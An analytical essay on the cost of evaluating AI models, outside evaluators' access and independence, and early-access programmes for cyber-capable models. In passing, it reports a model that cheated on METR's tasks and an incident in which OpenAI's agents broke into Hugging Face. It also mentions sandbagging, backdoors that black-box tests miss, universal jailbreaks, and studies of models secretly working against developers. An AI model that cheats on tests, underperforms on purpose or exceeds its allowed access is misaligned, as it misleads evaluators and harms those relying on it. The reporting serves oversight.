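The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, but evaluators mostly want to test the newest models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark scores with the prices of AI models between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about five- to tenfold each year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold.

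Testing can cost as much as before, or more, even as token prices fall, because newer models are often larger and write much more before they answer. As Gundlach and colleagues explain, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill still rises tenfold. Across all the models in their data, the cost of testing stayed flat or increased. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the average cost stayed roughly the same, but testing some models cost thousands of dollars. Their estimate of how fast prices fell on this benchmark is weak, because it rests on 13 models and its margin of error includes no fall at all.

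The cost of testing AI agents is harder to reduce than the cost of testing language models. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project spent roughly $100,000 testing 30 language models, or about $3,300 each. HAL recently spent about $40,000 on agent tests of nine models, or about $4,400 each. Evaluators could later cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the best such method for agent tests cuts computation by a factor of only two to three and a half. HAL's $40,000 also covers just one pass. Running eight passes to measure how consistent the agents are would cost about $320,000.

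Newer methods may reduce these costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a way to test many agents briefly and spend the rest of the budget on the promising ones. On SWE-bench, it met its selection target at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes software that predicts how a run will end and stops it early. Both methods were designed to compare agents on ordinary work, so they may be less useful to a safety evaluator, who could miss a run that seems to be failing after 10 million tokens but would succeed after 40 million.

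Expensive tests of today's models can also show what will be cheap later. Cottier (2025) argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a thorough evaluation programme costs millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it uncovers soon become affordable to many people. If prices kept falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, an attack that costs $300 in computation today would cost $30 to $60 next year.

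A frontier developer could easily pay the $320,000 for eight passes of HAL, but that could be the whole budget of a university group's project.

### Who looks better after a cheap test

A small testing budget usually favours the developer. Suppose two companies have identical models that misbehave in 1% of runs. An evaluator who can afford only 30 runs of the first model has a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The second company pays for 300 runs and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If both sets of results are published honestly, the model that was tested more will probably look more dangerous.

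The same thing can happen with abilities. As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that succeeds at 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A company's safety rules might treat the first result as acceptable and the second as grounds for stronger safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid those safeguards could choose the smaller token budget. UK AISI's findings show that this choice would affect the result, but they are not evidence that any developer has chosen a smaller budget to avoid safeguards.

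Wealth therefore doesn't always make a developer's model look safer. A rich company can afford to find more faults in its own model, and it may publish them, as OpenAI has done. But a law that penalised companies for the number of failures they reported would discourage this testing.

Evaluators can partly address this problem by publishing the budget with the result. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed budget is good enough when performance levels off early, but less useful when more spending keeps raising the score. In that case, an evaluator can report how quickly the score is still rising, or how much an agent must spend to reach a chosen score. UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra compute stops revealing harder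 tasks that a model can do. These practices don't pay for the runs, but they help readers see when an evaluator stopped too soon.

### Experts, test design and human baselines

Running a flawed test more times doesn't fix it. On the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. More runs would only give an evaluator a more precise estimate of that figure.

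Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the people able to write good tests are becoming the real bottleneck. In their model, a published score *s* is the sum of three parts:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *q* is the model's true quality and *ξ* is a systematic error, for example because the test questions were in the training data. The last term is random noise, *ε*, divided by the benchmark's validity, *B*. A question adds most to *B* when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. Easy questions stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, questions that every model fails don't distinguish between them either, and leaked questions lose value at any difficulty. Extra runs can average out chance variation between attempts, but they don't change *ξ* or add harder questions.

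Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that each step up in question difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write the questions. They also show that a private company will invest too little in good tests if it receives only part of the benefit to society. Their evidence that qualified writers are scarce comes from data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour that may not represent the whole market.

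Epoch's Erdős benchmark is a partial counterexample. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how one mathematician, Thomas Bloom, chose the 68 problems from 652 that were still open and reviewed their wording in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. After that, Epoch could mark any number of attempts without hiring another expert, because models must write their proofs in Lean.

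But it took generations of mathematicians to find and study those problems, and the supply is limited. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, about two months after the benchmark appeared. This fits Esposito and Zhang's argument that a fixed benchmark loses value as models improve.

Most dangerous abilities also have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A hacking test can check automatically whether the agent got in, but someone with the right training has to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Expert review can take a lot of work. Adamczewski and Bloom report that First Proof, a project that tests AI on mathematics without requiring Lean, needed thirty expert referees to review 39 submissions, and that the organisers must repeat the effort for every new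 system. A biological safety test may need similarly careful review by experts who are also hard to hire.

Human baselines are scarce for the same reason. To say that a model can do 14 hours of skilled work, an evaluator needs to know how long skilled people take. If five experts each attempt a 20-hour task, one data point takes 100 hours of expert time. In May 2026, UK AISI acknowledged that its longer estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for them. The rise from two hours to 14 is probably real, since several kinds of test show gains from larger budgets, but the 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change.

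## Access for outside evaluators and who sets its terms

Even an outside evaluator with expert staff, good tests and a large token budget can examine only what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: the model itself, information about the model, and time. Evaluators often get little of each, which makes their results less reliable.

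### What each level of access shows

An evaluator using the *public API* has the same access as any customer. This can show whether ordinary users can get dangerous help. It shows less about what the model is capable of, because a model that refuses to answer may look the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Limits on how many requests a customer can send may also leave the evaluator with too few runs. The public API usually opens on release day, so customers can already use any dangerous capability the evaluator finds.

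Developers can also provide a *version without safeguards* by leaving out the training that makes a model refuse, or by switching off the classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. The evaluator can then estimate how much the model would help someone who had got past the safeguards. The evaluator also needs the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

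*Raw reasoning* is the model's full chain of thought, of which customers may see only a summary. It helps an evaluator tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or deliberately underperforming, and shows whether the model suspects it is being tested. It is still incomplete evidence, since the written reasoning may leave out things that affected the model's answer.

All of this counts as *black-box access*, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Testing *checkpoints*, versions of the model that the developer saved during training, also counts. By comparing checkpoints, evaluators can estimate when a bad behaviour appeared. But no one can try every possible input, and black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

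*Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. One useful part is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A developer can save an outside evaluator a lot of compute by sharing the probabilities its model gives to each token. Suppose a dangerous answer has four tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.2, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 1,900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas one who can read the probabilities can calculate the figure directly. This method works best for short, fixed answers, because a long answer can be worded in too many ways to add up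 all their probabilities.

*White-box access* covers all the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and gradients (which show how a small change to the model would change its output). Evaluators can use these to search for weaknesses more efficiently and look for internal signs of deception. On open-weight models, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, since evaluators can work on its premises or through a special API. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box testing on a closed model.

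Evaluators can learn things from internal documents and staff that they can't learn by testing the model. The developer's full test reports show whether it published only its best runs. Records of its safeguards show what it monitors, and employees can explain what the records leave out. Without this access, an evaluator can report how a model behaved but has little basis for judging whether the company follows its own safety rules.

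Short deadlines limit what evaluators can do with any of these kinds of access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, but an evaluator can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents in three days.

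Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, raw reasoning, versions without safeguards | Outline of the training data, list of safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
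| AL3 | Also all activations, gradients and classifiers | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

They regard AL1 as the minimum under the EU code and AL2 as something developers could provide today. The code requires only "appropriate" access, so a developer could interpret it differently. SecureBio's four days and Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra were far less time than the lowest level requires.

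### Access as a favour

Outside evaluators generally cannot buy access to unreleased models, however much money they have. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, the organisation takes no payment for its evaluations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

A developer can therefore influence an evaluator without paying it, by giving it less access next time, and may not even have to threaten this. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. In their report on the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had shaped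 their judgement calls in drafting and redacting it. They stood by their findings, so this is evidence of pressure on the wording but doesn't prove that a conclusion changed.

UK AISI's unfinished test of GPT-5.5 shows that even a government institute depends on what the developer provides. According to Transformer, the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI reported that outside testers it had organised confirmed that the repaired version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified, but UK AISI could not check this itself.

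The problem of outside evaluators not testing a model's final version goes back at least to GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes a statement about tests by ARC, the organisation from which METR later split off. According to the statement, ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the version OpenAI launched.

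A developer can also control what an evaluator publishes. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a version without safeguards, along with raw reasoning and answers to questions about OpenAI's practices. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

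The published post reported that Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The cheating made the main measurement almost useless: Sol could handle tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published earlier, in May, covered part of a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. So evaluators who depend on developers for access can still publish harsh findings, though readers can't tell from published reports what a developer might have blocked or an evaluator decided not to write.

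### Researchers without an agreement

Most researchers have no special arrangement with a developer and use the public API. Its terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, even though testing safeguards requires such attempts. Developers monitor use and may close the account of anyone who sends hundreds of dangerous requests, whatever their purpose. In 2024, the researcher Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned Southen after he showed its model reproducing images from films.

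Researchers may also fear being sued for breach of contract or under American computer-misuse law. A wealthy developer can afford a long court case, while a graduate student might drop a project after one letter from a lawyer.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for outside researchers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, a developer could let an independent body such as a university vet applicants, or offer a proper appeal to people whose accounts it has closed. The legal promise would not protect someone who misused what they found.

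A safe harbour would make outside testing less risky, but researchers would still have only black-box access to the released model. It would, however, help people whom a developer would never have chosen as evaluators.

### The September pledges and the talks that followed

In September 2026, two developers promised outside evaluators much more than short tests before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

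On 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these included time for the developer to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but it could also keep unfavourable findings from the public until after a launch.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House document from that month did not specify how independent evaluation should work.

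Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that it normally redacts confidential information. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

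Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it is creating three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
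- In the third, they have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

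SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier and so lacks the freedom from editorial control that Amodei called for. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose in September, also has more limited access than METR.

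### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

During these talks, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators and warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

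OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It described an internal investigation and a breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

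The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking company secrets, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

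Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Both versions could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential information and also be an inconvenient critic. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not end the relationship. On 22 October METR reported several new weaknesses it had found in a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR.

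The dismissals could weaken outside review, whatever the reason for them. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to mention what the documents leave out. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after talking to METR, and who doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. California had sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, a state can ask the court to order a company to hand over internal records, but evaluators must work with what the company agrees to show them.

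| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Staff and time | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company hardware and offices | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Early-stage review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, including supporting evidence |
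| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in one large training run; a second study of monitoring still under discussion | First phase limited to that run | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Can publish, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
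| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring training and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's contract with OpenAI limits what Apollo can investigate. Apollo can examine training code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

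Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes at length, also forbid it to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also makes poorly documented problems harder to publish.

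METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI make the best comparison because the same evaluator negotiated with two rich developers in the same autumn. At Anthropic, METR's staff can look into risks, incidents and practices across the company. At OpenAI, they study one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, although METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's October proposal. METR had suggested that outside investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. METR's budget and ability can't explain the difference between the agreements, so it must come from what each developer was willing to accept or what METR asked of each.

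Critics quickly concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said outsiders need to talk to employees because "they help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly abandoning. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the published terms support its description.

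OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI currently gives them more access than most outside evaluators have had, but much less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week assessment as an initial exercise. The study planned for 2027 would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would partly address the complaint in thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

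Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent, because its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models. According to the same newsletter, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may deserve credit for refusing, but it is difficult for a firm to judge a company that might make it another offer.

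### Trade secrets and the case for limits

Developers have real reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. An evaluator that works with several companies could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and a list of working jailbreaks would help criminals if it leaked. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Supervising evaluators also takes up the time of staff who could be working on safety.

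Many evaluators accept part of this argument. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for confidential details before publication. The companies and evaluators have also discussed having employees monitor embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets better than monitoring. It would also interfere less with the review, because employees may speak less freely when a colleague is in the room. But it would make staffing harder for evaluators, who already have few qualified people.

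Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries have dealt with similar risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts, record which files they open and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. None of these measures requires the developer to control the evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic itself has compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. But a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, and embedded evaluators lack that protection.

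Even with better security, the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a developer redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, competitors would want to know how. The public would also have an interest in knowing, because the change could make the model much harder to monitor. But it would be a detail of architecture, which Anthropic does not let METR see. METR could report that it had not seen the architecture without being able to say whether that mattered.

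## Early model access for selected customers and governments

Developers also decide which customers and government agencies can use a powerful model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Early users mostly want to find flaws in their own software before criminals do, and nobody expects them to judge whether the model is safe. But they include government agencies and large companies that lobby on AI policy, so the choice of early users could affect public oversight. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access has created a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

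### Price, relationship and need

A developer that cannot or will not serve everyone can ration a model by price, relationship or need. Rationing by price gives access to anyone who pays. Rationing by relationship favours organisations the developer already deals with, such as customers, investors and suppliers. Rationing by need favours those who would suffer most without the model, or whose use of it would protect the most people.

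Money helps applicants most directly when a developer rations early access by price. When the developer rations by relationship, a company may get access because it has already spent millions on the developer's other products. Rationing by need can favour poor applicants, but large companies often have a strong claim too, because so many people rely on their software. A good test of which method a developer is really using is therefore whether it gives access to an organisation that has great need but no commercial tie to the developer.

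### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through a partner programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, or $2 million each if split evenly among 50 participants. After the trial period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

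Anthropic was paying at first, so price kept few people out. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic chose companies for their business relationships or their need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already did business with Anthropic, but much of the world runs on their software, so Anthropic could have chosen a similar list based on need alone.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, had great need for access and no obvious commercial tie to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that CISA still had no access two weeks after the launch, although some other government agencies did. About two months after the launch, Defense One (2026) was still describing CISA's access as imminent. The delay shows that need alone was not enough. It doesn't show that money was the reason,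 because the selection process was not public and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic passed CISA over, the White House held it back, or CISA was slow to ask.

The American government also influenced who else got access to Mythos. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough compute. One unnamed source told the Wall Street Journal that more users could make it harder for the government to use Mythos itself, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. If that source is right, the government, an early user, was trying to protect its own access by keeping others out. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington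 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and explained its choice more clearly than before. A successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is rationing by need, but Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how it applied that criterion. The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). If ENISA's access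 began with this group, it came eight weeks after JPMorganChase's.

Anthropic has since made this kind of model much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% below those of Mythos Preview, but only vetted organisations can use the model. Since 6 October, security teams have applied through a verification programme with three levels of access. Being a customer can also help an organisation get access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that Anthropic opened a trial of the earlier Mythos 5 to eligible customers of Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations.

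### Astra and OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI first gave Astra to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Other paying users were due to wait much less time than most organisations that wanted Mythos Preview. Access is restricted for longer on versions that refuse fewer hacking requests. OpenAI had introduced two new levels of Daybreak access on 10 August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders. Many defenders had found that ordinary models refused to help with legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

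To decide who gets Daybreak access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. These criteria mostly concern need and safety, but they leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. A global security firm can show more easily than a hospital with two IT staff that it would help the whole field. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that approval is not automatic.

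A separate scheme offers subsidised credits to non-profits, open-source maintainers and organisations that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither money nor access. Other Daybreak users presumably pay for what they use. OpenAI also runs a partner programme for companies that want to build security products on its models. Its engineers help build the product if OpenAI thinks the company is a good fit, so getting this help depends largely on the company's relationship with OpenAI.

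### How early access could become influence

The most direct benefit of early access is what Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls a "head start" in fixing weaknesses. By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some repairs help the wider public. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and the fix protects anyone who installs the update. A repair to a bank's private software, however, mainly helps the bank and its customers. Flaws must also be checked and patched after they are found, and Anthropic now regards this work as the bottleneck.

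Early access could affect oversight if a government later required companies to fix the kinds of flaws that these models find. Early users could accept a short deadline that others could not meet, and might lobby for one. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Early users also gain first-hand knowledge. In April, JPMorganChase could have told a legislator what Mythos Preview found in the bank's own systems, while CISA would have had to rely on others' accounts. Anthropic's plans for Glasswing included security recommendations written with leading security organisations, possibly covering standards for regulated industries. Participants would be obvious people to consult, which gives them a plausible route to influence, but nobody has traced a rule or standard to such influence.

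The public may also hear about restricted models mainly from people who do business with the developer. OpenAI's partner page quotes Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, as "encouraged by the early capabilities" of GPT-5.5. Akamai may well be right, but it hoped to build on the model, and outsiders without the same access could not check its judgement.

Early users, like outside evaluators, have a reason not to offend the supplier, which could end their access. The evidence that this changes early users' behaviour is weak. In spring 2026, the American government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some agencies still wanted Mythos, and the White House was negotiating terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance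 that would let agencies get around the label, according to Axios' *Scoop* (29 April 2026). The government may have softened its position because it wanted the model, but this could also have been a sensible response to a new security threat, and Anthropic didn't have to threaten anything.

The government risked offending Anthropic again on 12 June, when it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic had released publicly with safeguards. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer that day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Access to Mythos clearly did not make the American government defer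 to Anthropic. A small agency or company has no such power over a developer and might be more careful, but no one has documented a case in which an early user toned down its criticism to keep its access.

### The security case for limited release

The strongest reason to limit access is that the same model can help attackers and defenders. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If everyone had received it on the same day, criminals could have exploited those flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also argues for giving trusted defenders the best models before attackers use such abilities on a large scale.

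A small group is also easier to keep secure. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use the model, independently of the others. The chance of this happening at least once in a month is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. With 100,000, it is almost certain. Even a small group carries some risk. Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos when only about 50 organisations had it.

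But restricting access also leaves flaws unrepaired at organisations outside the group, and attackers may find them with other tools. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. The security case is therefore much stronger for a short restriction than for a long one. It also gives a developer a reason to start with a small group, but doesn't justify choosing its best customers.

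Suppose a developer has one early-access place left and three applicants: a large bank that spends millions on the developer's other products, a small network of hospitals, and the national regulator that supervises banks' security. Checking one organisation's software means reading 2 billion tokens and writing 100 million, which would cost $62,500 at the price of Mythos Preview.

| Rationed by | Large bank | Small hospital network | National regulator |
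|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Can pay easily | May have to cut something else | Can probably pay, but may need budget approval |
| Relationship | Comes first | Has little to offer the developer | Depends on relations with the government |
| Need | Strong, because a break-in could affect millions | Strong for its patients, but they are few | Must understand the danger in order to supervise the banks |

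If the developer's only aim is to protect the most people, it has a good reason to choose the bank, even if the bank has never bought anything from it. The hospitals would fail a test based on 100 million people. They also probably bought most of their software, so they couldn't repair it themselves. Admitting the company that makes their patient-record system would protect them and many other hospitals. Anthropic's June expansion similarly included many suppliers whose code other organisations rely on.

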